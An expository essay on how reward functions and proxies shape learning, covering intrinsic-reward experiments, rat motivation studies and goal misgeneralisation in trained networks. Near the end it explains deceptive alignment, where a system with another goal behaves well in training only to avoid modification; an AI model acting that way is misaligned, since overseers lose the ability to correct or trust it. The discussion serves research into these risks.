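The agents in Singh and colleagues' 2009 experiment are Q-learners on a 6 × 6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners differ from one life to the next. Fitness rises by one for each step on which the agent isn't hungry, and a meal holds off hunger for a single step. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and after a drink thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 on each step. Reward could depend only on hunger and thirst. Of the 3,240 reward functions that the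 experimenters tried over lives of 75,000 steps, the best gave −0.05 to an agent that was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 to one that was only hungry. (It gave positive rewards to agents that had just eaten, but they spent little time in that state.)

The difference between the two figures, 0.04, works as a penalty for thirst. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone had such a penalty, and fitness peaked when the penalty was 0.04. Other reward functions kept the agent free of thirst for far longer, but they made this so rewarding that the agent ate too little. Rewarding water therefore helped only within a narrow range. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) later found a still better reward function for the same task with genetic programming, a search method that evolves small programs. One advantage was that the search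 wasn't limited to a preset list of values.

A proxy can be worth rewarding before the resource exists. In another of Singh and colleagues' experiments, food was found only in closed boxes, and in one condition there was no food for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best reward function still favoured opening boxes. When food arrived, agents with this reward function already knew how to reach the boxes and open them, whereas agents rewarded only for eating had to start learning then.

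Sorg's fish-or-bait experiment varies the agent's lifespan directly. A Q-learner can eat worms in one corner of a grid, and the designer values each worm eaten at 0.04. It can also carry a worm uneaten to another corner and exchange it for a fish worth 1. Eating worms is easy to learn, but learning to fish takes about 12,000 steps. Sorg searched for the best reward function for each lifespan from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. To make the comparison fair, he also added a constant to the designer's own reward and tuned it, because the constant affects how a new Q-learner explores.

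With the best reward function, agents switched from worms to fish at a lifespan of 26,000 steps. With the designer's reward, they didn't switch until 40,000 and stayed about 450 points behind from then on. At lifespans between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, an agent has time to learn to fish but not enough time afterwards to profit from it. The best reward function for these lifespans strongly rewards eating worms and punishes eating fish, although the designer values a fish 25 times as much as a worm. From 26,000 steps, it rewards fish and punishes worms, and the penalty keeps the agent from stopping to eat worms, which are easier to get.

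The best reward also depends on how the agent explores. An agent that moves at random more often is more likely to eat the worm on the way to the fish, and it has to live longer before fishing is worth rewarding.

### Tastes as corrections to beliefs

The economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) reach a similar conclusion about human preferences in *Information, evolution and utility*. They ask why people enjoy food and sex for their own sake, when only descendants count for natural selection. They answer that evolution can't give people an accurate prior understanding of what causes what, and that tastes make up for some of the resulting mistakes.

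In their model, an animal decides whether to eat some food that it could get. If it eats, it survives to reproduce with probability p, and if it doesn't, with probability q. The true benefit of eating is Δ = p − q, which the animal can't observe. It has noisy signals about p and q, turns both into estimates by the same rule, and arrives at an estimated benefit δ. If reproducing is worth 1 to the animal and eating is worth y in itself, it eats when

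y + δ > 0

An animal that cares only about reproducing has y = 0. Suppose a long run of good years leads it to underestimate the benefit of eating by 0.05 every time, so that δ = Δ − 0.05. With y = 0, it refuses food whenever the true benefit, Δ, is between 0 and 0.05. With y = 0.05, it eats exactly when Δ > 0, which is always the right choice, even though its estimate of the benefit is still too low.

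More generally, a small rise in y changes only the decisions in which the animal was almost indifferent. It pays to raise y as long as eating is beneficial on average in those cases, so the best value satisfies

E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0

Preferences over reproduction alone are therefore good enough if this equation holds at y = 0, meaning that eating and abstaining are equally good, on average, whenever the animal thinks they are. An animal that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule from an accurate prior meets this condition however noisy its signals are, because its estimates already account for the noise. A lack of information therefore doesn't justify a taste for food unless the animal also misinterprets the information it has. Even then, its errors might happen to cancel at the point of indifference, which is presumably why Samuelson and Swinkels write that utility for outcomes alone is optimal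 "if and generically only if" the animal processes its signals flawlessly.

Samuelson and Swinkels argue that evolution can adjust a taste much more easily than it can improve beliefs. If some animals like carrots slightly more than others do, selection favours those whose choices turn out best, however complicated the chemistry behind the result. To build in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects, evolution would have to search by trial and error through a far larger space of possible brains. Crediting the economist Arthur Robson, they add that an animal cannot easily learn from its own offspring either. They cite an estimate that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time. By the usual statistical standards, it would take more than a thousand encounters with each of two partners to tell a 2% chance from a 4% one.

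The model also predicts which proxies should become tastes. A taste only has to account for the part of an action's value that the animal doesn't already recognize. An animal that enjoys sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't also need to enjoy courtship.

A single taste can't correct errors that differ between situations. If the animal in the example judges hunting trips accurately, its extra 0.05 for meat will lead it to take some trips that aren't worth the danger. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest this is why food within reach is so hard to resist. If leaving visible food uneaten is unpleasant, that encourages eating it without making a distant hunt more attractive. This would explain why cashews are harder to ignore in a bowl on the table than in the pantry.

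The argument assumes that one rule has to interpret every signal. Samuelson and Swinkels admit that this is unrealistic if taken literally, but argue that any brain's rules must be coarse compared with the situations it meets. Their defense seems plausible, but the model was built to explain why people enjoy many things, so the fact that they do is only weak evidence for it.

### When the limits or the surroundings change

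On both accounts, a proxy helps by making up for a weakness in the agent, so there is less reason to reward it as the weakness disappears. Sorg points out that an agent with no limits already achieves the best possible score on the objective, so no reward function can improve on that. But the gain doesn't always shrink as the agent improves. In the worm experiment, it was zero for a bird that didn't plan, rose as the bird planned further ahead, and returned to zero at a planning depth of 8. Sorg and colleagues saw part of this pattern in a standard control task, in which a learner has to swing the tip of a two-jointed arm above a line. Rewarding the height of the tip helped at every resolution of the learner's value function except the coarsest, at which the learner couldn't use the information. Improving a very weak agent may therefore make a proxy more useful at first and less useful later.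 Capable agents also still have limits if the world is too large to model exactly, as Sorg expects.

A second consequence is that a reward function is optimal only for the agent and environments used in the search. The best reward for a fish-or-bait agent that lives 25,000 steps punishes fishing, so an agent with the same reward that lived 50,000 steps would eat worms its whole life. Evolutionary traps are the equivalent in the wild. Reward functions learned from data have a similar weakness. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* warns that a reward function with a low error on its data can still lead to a policy that does very badly, mainly because optimising the policy changes which situations it encounters.

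Some proxies work across more environments than others. Sorg and colleagues tested two more grids that the bird's world model can't represent correctly. One has a dark room in which the bird can't tell two squares apart, and the other has a fan that blows it away from the worm. The best reward in each penalised going where the model's recent predictions had been poor. Birds in the windy grid that were given the reward tuned for the dark room ate 0.0782 worms per step, compared with 0.0806 for the reward tuned to the windy grid and 0.0335 for a reward based only on eating. A likely reason is that this proxy measures the bird's own weakness, which stays the same wherever the bird goes, whereas a green lamp is specific to one building. The evidence is slight, though, since the two grids are much alike and the bird is the same in both.

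All these rewards came from searches that scored each candidate, sometimes thousands of them, on the true objective. A designer who can't measure the objective can't run such a search, and can't be sure that a given proxy is better than nothing.

In practice, people usually search for a good reward by hand. The true measure of a task is often sparse, for example 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and a learner may rarely come across it. Experts therefore replace it with a reward that gives more frequent feedback, and adjust this by trial and error until the agent performs well. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed people doing this in a controlled setting that imitated experts' usual work. They found evidence of overfitting, in which designers choose a reward function that suits the learning algorithm they tested with but may not suit another.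 Fish-or-bait shows how easily this can happen, since changing only the rate of random moves changes which food the designer should reward.

Booth and colleagues also found that experts tend to judge each situation and action separately, by how good it is compared with the others. A learner maximises the total reward, so a sensible ranking can produce the wrong behaviour. In the food-and-water grid, for example, a designer might correctly rank the outcomes by giving 1 for a step on which the agent has just eaten, 0.8 for one on which it is hungry but able to eat, and 0 for one on which it is thirsty. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking collects close to 0.8 per step. One that walks to the food and back spends part of each trip thirsty and averages roughly 0.6 at best, so the agent will eat less as it gets better at maximising reward.

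## How value is stored and when it follows a change in need

An animal's needs change over a day, and it often chooses between actions whose outcomes it learned about when its needs were different. Whether its choices follow the change depends on what it stored when it was rewarded, which can differ between animals with the same sensors and reward history.

### Cached values and goal-directed control

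Suppose a hungry rat can press a lever for a food pellet or pull a chain for a sip of sugar water. A pellet is worth 1 to the rat and a sip is worth 0.8. A rat with cached values stores one number for each action, Q(a), and adjusts it after every reward r:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r − Q(a)]

This is the temporal-difference update for an action that leads directly to its reward, with no later reward to count. After enough practice, Q(lever) is close to 1 and Q(chain) is close to 0.8. What the reward was cannot be determined from either number.

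A goal-directed rat stores which outcomes follow each action and what each outcome is worth, and combines the two when it chooses:

Q(a) = Σ P(o|a) × U(o, m)

The sum is over the possible outcomes o. P(o|a) is the probability that action a leads to o, and U(o, m) is the worth of o when the body is in state m. If each action always produces its outcome, the sum is 1 for the lever and 0.8 for the chain, so this rat prefers the lever too.

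Each rat now eats some pellets in another cage, with no lever or chain, and then gets an injection of lithium chloride that makes it ill. The worth of a pellet drops to −1.

| Rat | Value of lever (pellet) | Value of chain (sugar water) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either rat, before the illness | 1 | 0.8 | Lever |
| Cached values, after the illness | 1 | 0.8 | Lever |
| Goal-directed, after the illness | −1 | 0.8 | Chain |
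| Cached values, after earning one more pellet | 0 | 0.8 | Chain |

The illness changed U(pellet), which only the goal-directed rat uses. The other rat has to press the lever and eat the pellet before its Q(lever) changes. With α = 0.5, doing so once lowers Q(lever) from 1 to 1 + 0.5 × (−1 − 1) = 0.

*Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) explains why a brain might use both methods. A world model takes little experience to learn, but using it can take a lot of computation. With two choices at each of ten steps, there are 1,024 sequences to compare. A cached value can be looked up immediately, but it takes more experience to learn because each update relies on other estimates that are wrong at first.

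### Adams and Dickinson's rats

In 1981, the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson tested which method rats use. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of pellet and received another kind whatever they did. While the rats could not reach the lever, the experimenters used lithium chloride to give some of them an aversion to the pellets they had worked for, and others an aversion to the free ones. When the rats could press the lever again, it no longer produced anything. Those with an aversion to the pellets they had worked for pressed less than those with an aversion to the free ones.

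Both groups had eaten both kinds of pellet and both had been ill, so neither the illness nor a dislike of the apparatus explains the difference. Withholding the pellets was also essential. If the rats had relied only on cached values, each unrewarded press would have lowered Q(lever) by the same proportion in both groups, and they would have slowed down together. The rats must have used a memory of which pellet the lever produced.

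Adams found in 1982 that an aversion to the pellets reduced pressing after 100 rewarded presses but not after 500. Psychologists call the overtrained behaviour a habit, and the usual explanation is that cached values come to control it with practice. Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain relies on whichever estimate is more certain. That would explain the shift, because a cached value becomes more accurate with practice while a long calculation remains prone to error.

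Dayan and Berridge suggest another explanation, which they call defocusing. An overtrained rat may still predict an outcome, but only as "tasty food" and not as the particular pellet that made it ill. This vaguer prediction doesn't include the aversion, which is attached to the particular pellet. The standard test is therefore harder to interpret, since a rat that ignores devaluation could still be planning. Feeding the rat until it is full might distinguish the two explanations, because satiety affects all food and should lower the worth of "tasty food" but not a cached value.

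Cues can also keep their value after the reward they signal is no longer valued. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, describes an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues in which rats learned that a cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then made the rats averse to the sugar water and gave them a lever that produced only the cue. The rats still pressed it. Rigoli concludes that the cue had become valuable in itself. That is the simplest reading, although a vague prediction of something sweet could have produced the same result.

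### The lever that signalled salt

A change in bodily need is a harder test than an aversion, because the animal may never have been in the new state before. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, ran such a test on 12 rats. A metal lever slid into the cage with a sound, and then a tube implanted in the rat's mouth squirted in a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. A second lever, with a different sound, preceded a squirt of sugar solution, and a third was followed by nothing. Touching the levers had no effect on the squirts.

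The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected them with a diuretic and a hormone that together produce a strong appetite for salt. Laboratory food contains plenty of sodium, so the rats had presumably never been short of it.

The next day, the levers appeared without any squirts. The first time the salt lever appeared that day, the rats approached, sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pushed it down over ten times more than on any earlier day. Their response to the other two levers didn't change, so they weren't just more excitable. More than 80% of the rats also licked their lips or paws as rats do when they taste something pleasant, although the salt solution had only ever disgusted them.

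Later that day the squirts resumed, and the rats reacted to the salt with about 40 times as many signs of pleasure as on any day before the injections. Yet the lever became no more attractive after they tasted the salt. If the attraction had come from a cached value, tasting the salt should have strengthened it. After five days with free access to a weaker salt solution, the rats found the lever partly repulsive again, though they had not tasted the 9% solution since the day of the test.

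Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that the sugar lever may have helped by teaching the rats that a metal lever could be attractive. But that can't explain why the salt lever gained so much appeal and the third lever gained none. Earlier experiments with flavours support the same conclusion. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes rats that had drunk a sour or bitter liquid mixed with salt. When their sodium later ran low, they sought out the sour or bitter liquid without salt, even if they had not yet tasted salt while short of sodium.

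A cached value can't produce this result, because every experience had made the lever's value more negative. Goal-directed control can't either if U(salt, depleted) has to come from memory, because the rats had no memory of salt in the depleted state and all their memories of the strong solution were bad.

### The lever that produced sugar water

Rats in experiments by Dickinson and Bernard Balleine failed a test that looks similar. While hungry, they learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then made them thirsty instead and disconnected both devices. The rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, although only the lever had produced something to drink.

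Another group first had sessions with free sugar water and pellets while thirsty, with no lever or chain present. These rats then learned the two actions while hungry, like the others, and in the thirsty test they pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain. Rats that had the free sessions while hungry showed no such preference. Dickinson and Balleine call the missing step incentive learning, which is learning what an outcome is worth in a given bodily state by consuming it in that state.

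In the formula for goal-directed control, these rats had the right value for P(o|a) but the wrong one for U(o, m). Suppose sugar water and pellets are each worth 1 to a hungry rat, but 2 and 0.2 to a thirsty one. A rat that has never tried either while thirsty still uses the values it learned while hungry, so it values both actions at 1. After it drinks sugar water while thirsty, it values that action at 2 and the other still at 1. Choosing actions by their predicted outcomes therefore doesn't guarantee that behaviour follows need, because the rat may have stored an outcome's value in a different motivational state.

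The same happens when a need disappears. In a 1992 experiment by Balleine, which Rigoli also describes, rats learned while hungry to press a lever for food. Some then ate until they were full. When the lever produced nothing, the full rats pressed it as often as the hungry ones. When it produced food, the full rats stopped after a few trials, because they had learned that food was worth little to them in that state.

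Dayan and Berridge discuss an example from 1952 in which rats ran a maze containing both food and water, always while thirsty. When they first ran it hungry, they kept going to the water, and switched to the food only after eating it while hungry.

The sugar-water result depends on how familiar the drink is. Shipley and Colwill reported in 1996 that thirsty rats immediately favoured the action that earned sugar water, but their sugar solution was weaker. Dickinson and Balleine obtained the same result when they diluted theirs. They suggested that weak sugar water tastes much like plain water, which laboratory rats have drunk while thirsty all their lives, so the rats had done the incentive learning before the experiment began. The same argument could apply to salt. The rats' ordinary food may have tasted slightly salty, and they may sometimes have been slightly short of sodium, so they may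 already have learned something about salt in that state. But they would have had to apply what they had learned from slightly salty food to a solution that had disgusted them dozens of times.

### From the lever to the flap

Balleine's 1992 experiment included an unplanned second test. After pressing the lever, a rat had to push open a flap to reach the food. Rats trained while hungry and tested while full still pressed the lever frequently but didn't go on to open the flap. Rats trained while full and tested while hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. Within the same session, flap opening followed the rats' current need, while lever pressing followed their need during training.

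This makes it difficult to explain the two sets of results by the difference between Pavlovian and instrumental learning. In Pavlovian learning, a cue comes to trigger a response whether or not the response has any effect, as when the rats nibbled the salt lever. In instrumental learning, an animal learns to act because of what the action brings. Pressing a lever and opening a flap to get at food are both instrumental, but only lever pressing needed incentive learning.

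The flap was closer to the food in time and space. It may also have smelled of food, which would make it partly a cue. In 1995, Balleine and colleagues studied two-action sequences more systematically. They found that incentive learning had a small effect on the action nearest the food and a larger one on the earlier action, which suggests that distance from the food matters.

Experiments with cues show a similar gradient. Dayan and Berridge cite work by Peter Holland and Robert Rescorla in which changing the value of food immediately altered responses to cues that had come directly before it. The change had less effect on responses to cues that had only come before other cues, like the black square in Pavlov's experiment. In a later study by Holland, rats developed an aversion to a food after long training. When its cue came on, they put their heads into the food dish less often than before,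 but the cue still made them press harder on the lever that had produced the same food.

### Predicting the outcome and evaluating it now

Dayan and Berridge argue from the salt experiment that at least some Pavlovian cues carry more than cached values, contrary to what theorists had often assumed. The change in appetite affected the animals' response to that lever alone, so the lever must have led them to predict a salty taste, and not just something bad. The brain must then evaluate that taste according to the body's present state. The idea that a cue's attraction depends on present need goes back to the psychologist Frederick Toates in the 1980s, according to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*.

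*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* expresses the idea by adjusting a cached value with a factor κ (kappa), which depends on the state of the body and brain:

Ṽ(s) = κr + γV(s′)

Here r is the reward that previously came immediately after the cue, V(s′) is the cached value of whatever comes next, and Ṽ(s) is the cue's current attraction. In the state in which the animal learned, κ = 1, which leaves r unchanged. A positive κ can strengthen or weaken r but can't change its sign, so for the salt lever Robinson and Berridge use a version that adds log κ to r. If r = −1 and κ = 1, the log is 0 and the value stays at −1. If salt appetite raises κ to 7.4, the log is about 2 and the value rises to about +1.

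Dayan and Berridge (Berridge helped develop the κ model) think the formula describes the result but doesn't explain how the brain obtains it. To apply the right κ to each lever, the animal has to know which lever predicts salt and which predicts sugar. It also has to separate the immediate reward from the rest of the cached value. Both are parts of a world model. Dayan and Berridge say that nobody has yet proposed a complete algorithm to replace the formula.

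The formula implies a difference between near and distant cues. Suppose a light comes on, then the lever appears, and then the salt arrives. The light has no immediate reward to adjust, so with γ = 0.9 its value remains 0 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 even after the lever's value rises to +1. A complete world model using salt's new value would give the light 0.9 × 1 = +0.9. Holland and Rescorla's results fit the formula better than the world model, though they didn't test a new appetite for salt.

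Daw, Niv and Dayan attribute the sugar-water result to uncertainty rather than distance. A thirsty rat that plans may be able to work out the new worth of sugar water, but it is less certain of the answer because the state is unfamiliar. The cached value doesn't take thirst into account, so thirst doesn't make it less certain, and it controls behaviour until the rat learns the drink's new worth by tasting it. Dayan and Berridge add that a prediction triggered by a cue could be more certain, because the rat doesn't also have to judge whether its own action will work. This would explain the difference between the salt lever and the sugar-water lever. It could also explain the flap result, if a rat is more certain about what lies behind a flap than about the result of pressing a lever.

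### Built-in circuits for each need

Another explanation is that brains make two kinds of learned prediction. One is a general estimate of how good things are about to be. Like the value function, this estimate can be carried back over many steps by learning. The other kind is a narrow prediction about the body, such as that something salty is about to enter the mouth, which prepares responses like salivation. Older parts of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, receive these narrow predictions along with signals about the body's present state. Their innate wiring could include a rule that incoming salt is good when sodium is low, so a rat could act on the rule the first time its sodium fell.

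This would explain the difference in distance if the narrow predictions fade quickly as the outcome gets further away. Suppose, for illustration, that the general estimate keeps 90% of its strength for each step back from the outcome and a narrow prediction keeps 30%. One step before drinking, their strengths are 0.9 and 0.3. Three steps before, when the rat still has to press the lever, walk to the flap and open it, they are 0.73 and 0.03. The innate circuits then receive almost no sign that a drink is coming, and the rat relies on the general estimate, which it learned while hungry. The narrow prediction was strong for the salt lever because the lever came directly before the salt.

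One of Dickinson's own experiences illustrates the idea. On holiday in Sicily he ate watermelon, then drank too much wine that evening and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he saw it on the stalls, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. His aversion affected the last few steps of the plan but not the plan itself.

Surgical evidence supports a role for the older parts of the brain. Wirsig and Grill found in 1982 that rats without a neocortex, the outer layer that supports much of a mammal's flexible learning, could still change their response to a learned cue when they developed a salt appetite. It would be surprising if these rats did this through an elaborate search of possible futures. Dayan and Berridge note that a simpler association between a cue and a taste might be enough to produce the change.

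After gagging on the watermelon, however, a person would probably feel queasy at the thought of buying more, so at least some bodily predictions can affect distant plans once the person has tasted the food again. The contrast between the two experiments could also come from the substances, because a shortage of sodium can kill and evolution may have produced a special response to it. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* cites evidence that a first experience of sodium depletion immediately changes how much rats press for salt. Robinson and Berridge, however, cite experiments in which depleted rats did not pursue actions that had earned them salt until they had tasted it while depleted. They point out that a lever regularly paired with salt is itself a cue, so a rat may press the lever because it is attracted to it, regardless of what it expects the press to produce.

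### A separate value for each kind of reward

Millidge, Walton and Bogacz propose a method that needs no world model. An agent learns a separate value function for each kind of reward, such as energy, water and salt, and adds them up according to its present needs:

V = Σ mᵢVᵢ

Vᵢ is the value function for rewards of type i, and mᵢ is the weight on those rewards, which depends on the body's state. Each Vᵢ has its own temporal-difference update, which depends only on rewards of type i.

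For the salt experiment, let the salt lever have V_salt = 1 and V_sugar = 0, and the sugar lever the reverse. In a rat with enough sodium, the weights might be m_salt = −1 and m_sugar = 0.8. The salt lever is then worth −1 and the sugar lever 0.8. If sodium depletion raises m_salt to 0.7, the salt lever's value rises to 0.7 at once, while the sugar lever's stays at 0.8. When the rat recovers, m_salt and the salt lever's value both return to −1. Neither lever's learned V_salt or V_sugar changes during any of this.

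The method works because, when the reward at each step is a sum of parts, the total reward over time is the sum of the totals for each part. This sum is exact only if the agent keeps behaving as it did while learning and the weights stay constant over the period being counted. Eating changes the weights, since each mouthful reduces the need for the next, as in Keramati and Gutkin's drive formula. The sum can still be a good approximation over a short period.

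The sugar-water experiment is more of a problem:

| | V_energy | V_water | Total when hungry (m = 1, 0.2) | Total when thirsty (m = 0.2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever (sugar water) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Chain (pellets) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

With these figures, the rats should have switched to the lever as soon as they were thirsty. The model could avoid this prediction if rats learned about water only when thirsty. But then they should also learn about salt only when short of sodium, and Robinson and Berridge's rats learned about the salt lever when they had plenty of sodium. A rule limiting how far back the water values can spread would explain more, but it would make the model less simple.

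The method also can't account for Adams and Dickinson's experiment if all pellets share one value function. Lowering the weight on food would reduce the value of both kinds of pellet, but the rats treated them differently. Giving each food its own value function would solve this, but the agent would have many more values to learn.

### What neurons do when the cue first returns

Recordings might show where in the brain a cue's value changes. In *Dynamic Computation of Incentive Salience*, Tindell, Smith and colleagues (2009) recorded from the ventral pallidum, one of the main areas that receive signals from the nucleus accumbens (part of the ventral striatum). Dayan and Berridge report that neurons there fired more when a sound that signalled salt coincided with a salt appetite, even though the rats had not yet tasted the salt while they had that appetite. Neither the sound nor the appetite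 had this effect alone. The sound had no location that a rat could approach, so the firing can't have been a by-product of moving towards it.

Robinson and Berridge looked for the same combination in a separate group of rats by counting neurons containing Fos, a protein that many neurons produce after being active. In the ventral tegmental area, which holds the cell bodies of many dopamine neurons, the salt lever and the appetite together raised the count more than 450% above that of control rats. The appetite alone produced no significant rise there.

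In *Physiological state gates acquisition and expression of mesolimbic reward prediction signals*, Cone, Fortin and colleagues (2016) measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens while rats received a strong salt solution. Sodium depletion changed the dopamine response to the salt itself, even in rats that had never had salt while depleted. But a cue for salt evoked dopamine only after the rats had extensive experience of salt as a reward. After that, the response to the cue depended on the rat's current state.

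Other studies agree about the taste, including Ozawa and colleagues' recordings from mice. In the depleted rats described in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, salt produced even larger peaks in dopamine neuron activity than sucrose had. In *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch*, Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026) gave depleted rats salt until some had had enough. In those rats, the dopamine response fell sharply just before they stopped showing an appetite for the salt.

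Dopamine responses to cues that already signal a liked reward can also change quickly with need. *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner* describes rats that had their fill of either food or sucrose solution before a session. The cue for the reward they had just consumed evoked less dopamine than the other cue, and an analysis of seven rats found this difference within the first fifth of the session. *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* summarises other experiments in which food cues evoked more dopamine in hungry animals and water cues evoked more in thirsty ones. These results correspond to the later stage of Cone and colleagues' experiment, so they don't show what happens the first time an animal feels a need.

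The findings on salt cues don't strictly contradict each other. Fos counts don't show that the active cells were dopamine neurons, or that they released dopamine when the lever appeared. The ventral pallidum also receives signals from several other areas, so its response to the salt sound could change before the dopamine response does. If so, a rat could be attracted to the salt lever before its dopamine neurons had learned to respond to it. That would be hard to reconcile with the need-weighted model if dopamine carries the model's weighted total, because the total changes as soon as the weights do. It would also count against Dayan and Berridge's suggestion that dopamine reflects the newly calculated value. But Cone and colleagues and Robinson and Berridge used different procedures, so repeating the lever experiment while measuring dopamine would be a better test.

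### A need the agent has never felt

The accounts make different predictions about the first time an agent has a new need. The table gives each account's prediction for a cue directly before the outcome and for an action several steps earlier.

| How the agent obtains value | Cue directly before the outcome | Action several steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| One cached value | No change until new experience | No change until new experience |
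| World model with remembered worth | No change until it consumes the outcome in the new state | Same |
| World model with worth calculated from the body's state | Immediate change | Immediate change |
| Cached value with κ applied to the immediate reward | Immediate change | No change |
| Need-weighted value functions | Immediate change, if the need has its own built-in weight | Same |
| Innate circuits with short-range predictions | Immediate change, if evolution has built the circuit | Little or no change |

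Responses to the salt lever and the flap changed as soon as the need did, but responses to the sugar-water lever did not. The fourth and sixth rows fit this pattern best. But the results come from different needs, and apart from the work on sequences of actions, few of them vary only the distance from the outcome. A more direct test would use a single need that the rats had never felt and put the cue at several distances from the outcome. If responses to the cue changed together at every distance, the weighted model or a complete world model would look more likely.

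A full battery could be such a state for the two robots. While learning, each robot always reached the dock with its battery equally low, so a joule robot with cached values has never learned what docking is worth when it needs no charge. On its first day with a full battery, it will drive to the dock and receive nothing. If its value function takes the battery level as an input, it can learn from a few such trips to stay away when full and still dock when low, which is a form of incentive learning. A joule robot that plans with a formula for the charge its battery can accept will stay away from the dock on that first day. Both robots learned from energy, and they behave differently only because they obtain the value of docking in different ways.

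## Which goal a trained network acquires

If a robot plans with a formula for charge, its designer has written its goal into it. An ordinary neural network gets its goal from training. As with the two delivery robots, several goals can earn full reward in the situations the network meets in training, even if the reward function measures exactly the right resource.

### Several goals that fit the same record

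*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example of an AI assistant that learns to book flights from a user's past choices. The user, Alice, scores a flight as −price − 5 × stops − 3 × night, where night is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise. The assistant searches for weights that reproduce her choices and happens to find price − 5 × stops + 2 × night. In each past choice below, Alice took the flight listed first. The last two rows show an invented new choice.

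| Choice | Price | Stops | Night | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past 1 | 7 | 0 | 1 | −10 | 9 |
| Past 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | −12 | 1 |
| Past 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | −13 | 3 |
| Past 2 | 8 | 0 | 1 | −11 | 10 |
| Past 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | −13 | 2 |
| Past 2 | 7 | 1 | 0 | −12 | 2 |
| New | 4 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| New | 9 | 0 | 1 | −12 | 11 |

Both formulas ranked Alice's flight first both times. But the assistant now books the expensive night flight, which is worse for her. She had accepted high prices and night flights only to avoid stops, and two choices weren't enough to reveal that.

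Reinforcement learning has the same gap. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe an agent that earns reward for reaching a door in mazes where every door happens to be red. Heading for doors and heading for red things score equally well until the agent enters a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red. For a network that does its own planning, they write the problem as

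θ* = arg max over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = arg max over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

O_base is the objective used in training, and O_mesa is the objective the network's own planning uses. Training selects weights by how well the resulting behaviour scores on O_base. It never compares the two objectives directly, so any O_mesa that produces the same behaviour during training scores equally well.

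Two goals can earn the same reward in training even when the training record contains enough information to tell them apart. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and that reward depends only on the lamp. The timing of the reward shows that it comes from the lamp. But an agent that maximises button presses and one that maximises light both press the button as often as they can, so they earn the same reward.

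Some of the goals that fit are also easier to pursue than the intended one. Hubinger and colleagues treat a proxy as a calculation that training has already done for the network. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain doesn't need to. This is close to Samuelson and Swinkels's account of tastes, with training in place of evolution. Hubinger and colleagues' argument implies that proxies become more likely in complex environments, which offer more proxies and more calculation to save. The argument is informal, and the paper reports no experiments.

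### Absorbed and pointed-to objectives

Training may also align a network's goal with the reward function. Hubinger and colleagues distinguished two ways this could happen. The weight updates could build the objective into the network itself. Or the network could learn about the objective as a fact about the world, and its goal could be to achieve whatever that part of its world model describes.

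Suppose a company has two planning robots and posts a notice in the office describing what it wants them to do. One robot has learned the goal of charging its battery. The other pursues whatever goal is on the notice, which is currently charging. If the company changes the posted goal to delivering parcels, the second robot switches immediately, while the first keeps charging until someone retrains it. The second robot is easier to redirect, but it depends on the notice being accurate and on reading it correctly.

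A network could also model the training objective well without adopting it as its own goal. Hubinger and colleagues worried about deceptive alignment, in which a system pursues some other goal, understands what training rewards, and behaves well only to avoid modification. Such a system must have a goal that extends beyond the next weight update, have some understanding of the selection process, and expect the threat of modification to end eventually.

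They thought that pointing might need a shorter description than absorbing, because the environment supplies some of the information, but that it would take more computation, because the network has to look up its objective. However, a network has to model the objective before it can point to it, and by then it may already be deceptive. They described this as speculative. All three kinds of system could behave identically in training, so telling them apart would require either changing the situation or examining the network's internals.

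### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) provided the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, which occurs when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal other than the one its reward function specified. They trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, must avoid enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, beside a wall.

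When the experimenters put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still dodged the obstacles, so it had kept its skills. Langosco and colleagues contrast this with a failure of capability, in which an agent dies or gets stuck. The agent had learned to handle new terrain by training on thousands of varied levels, but it couldn't learn from them to prefer the coin to the end of the level because the coin was always at the end. When the experimenters placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more reliably.

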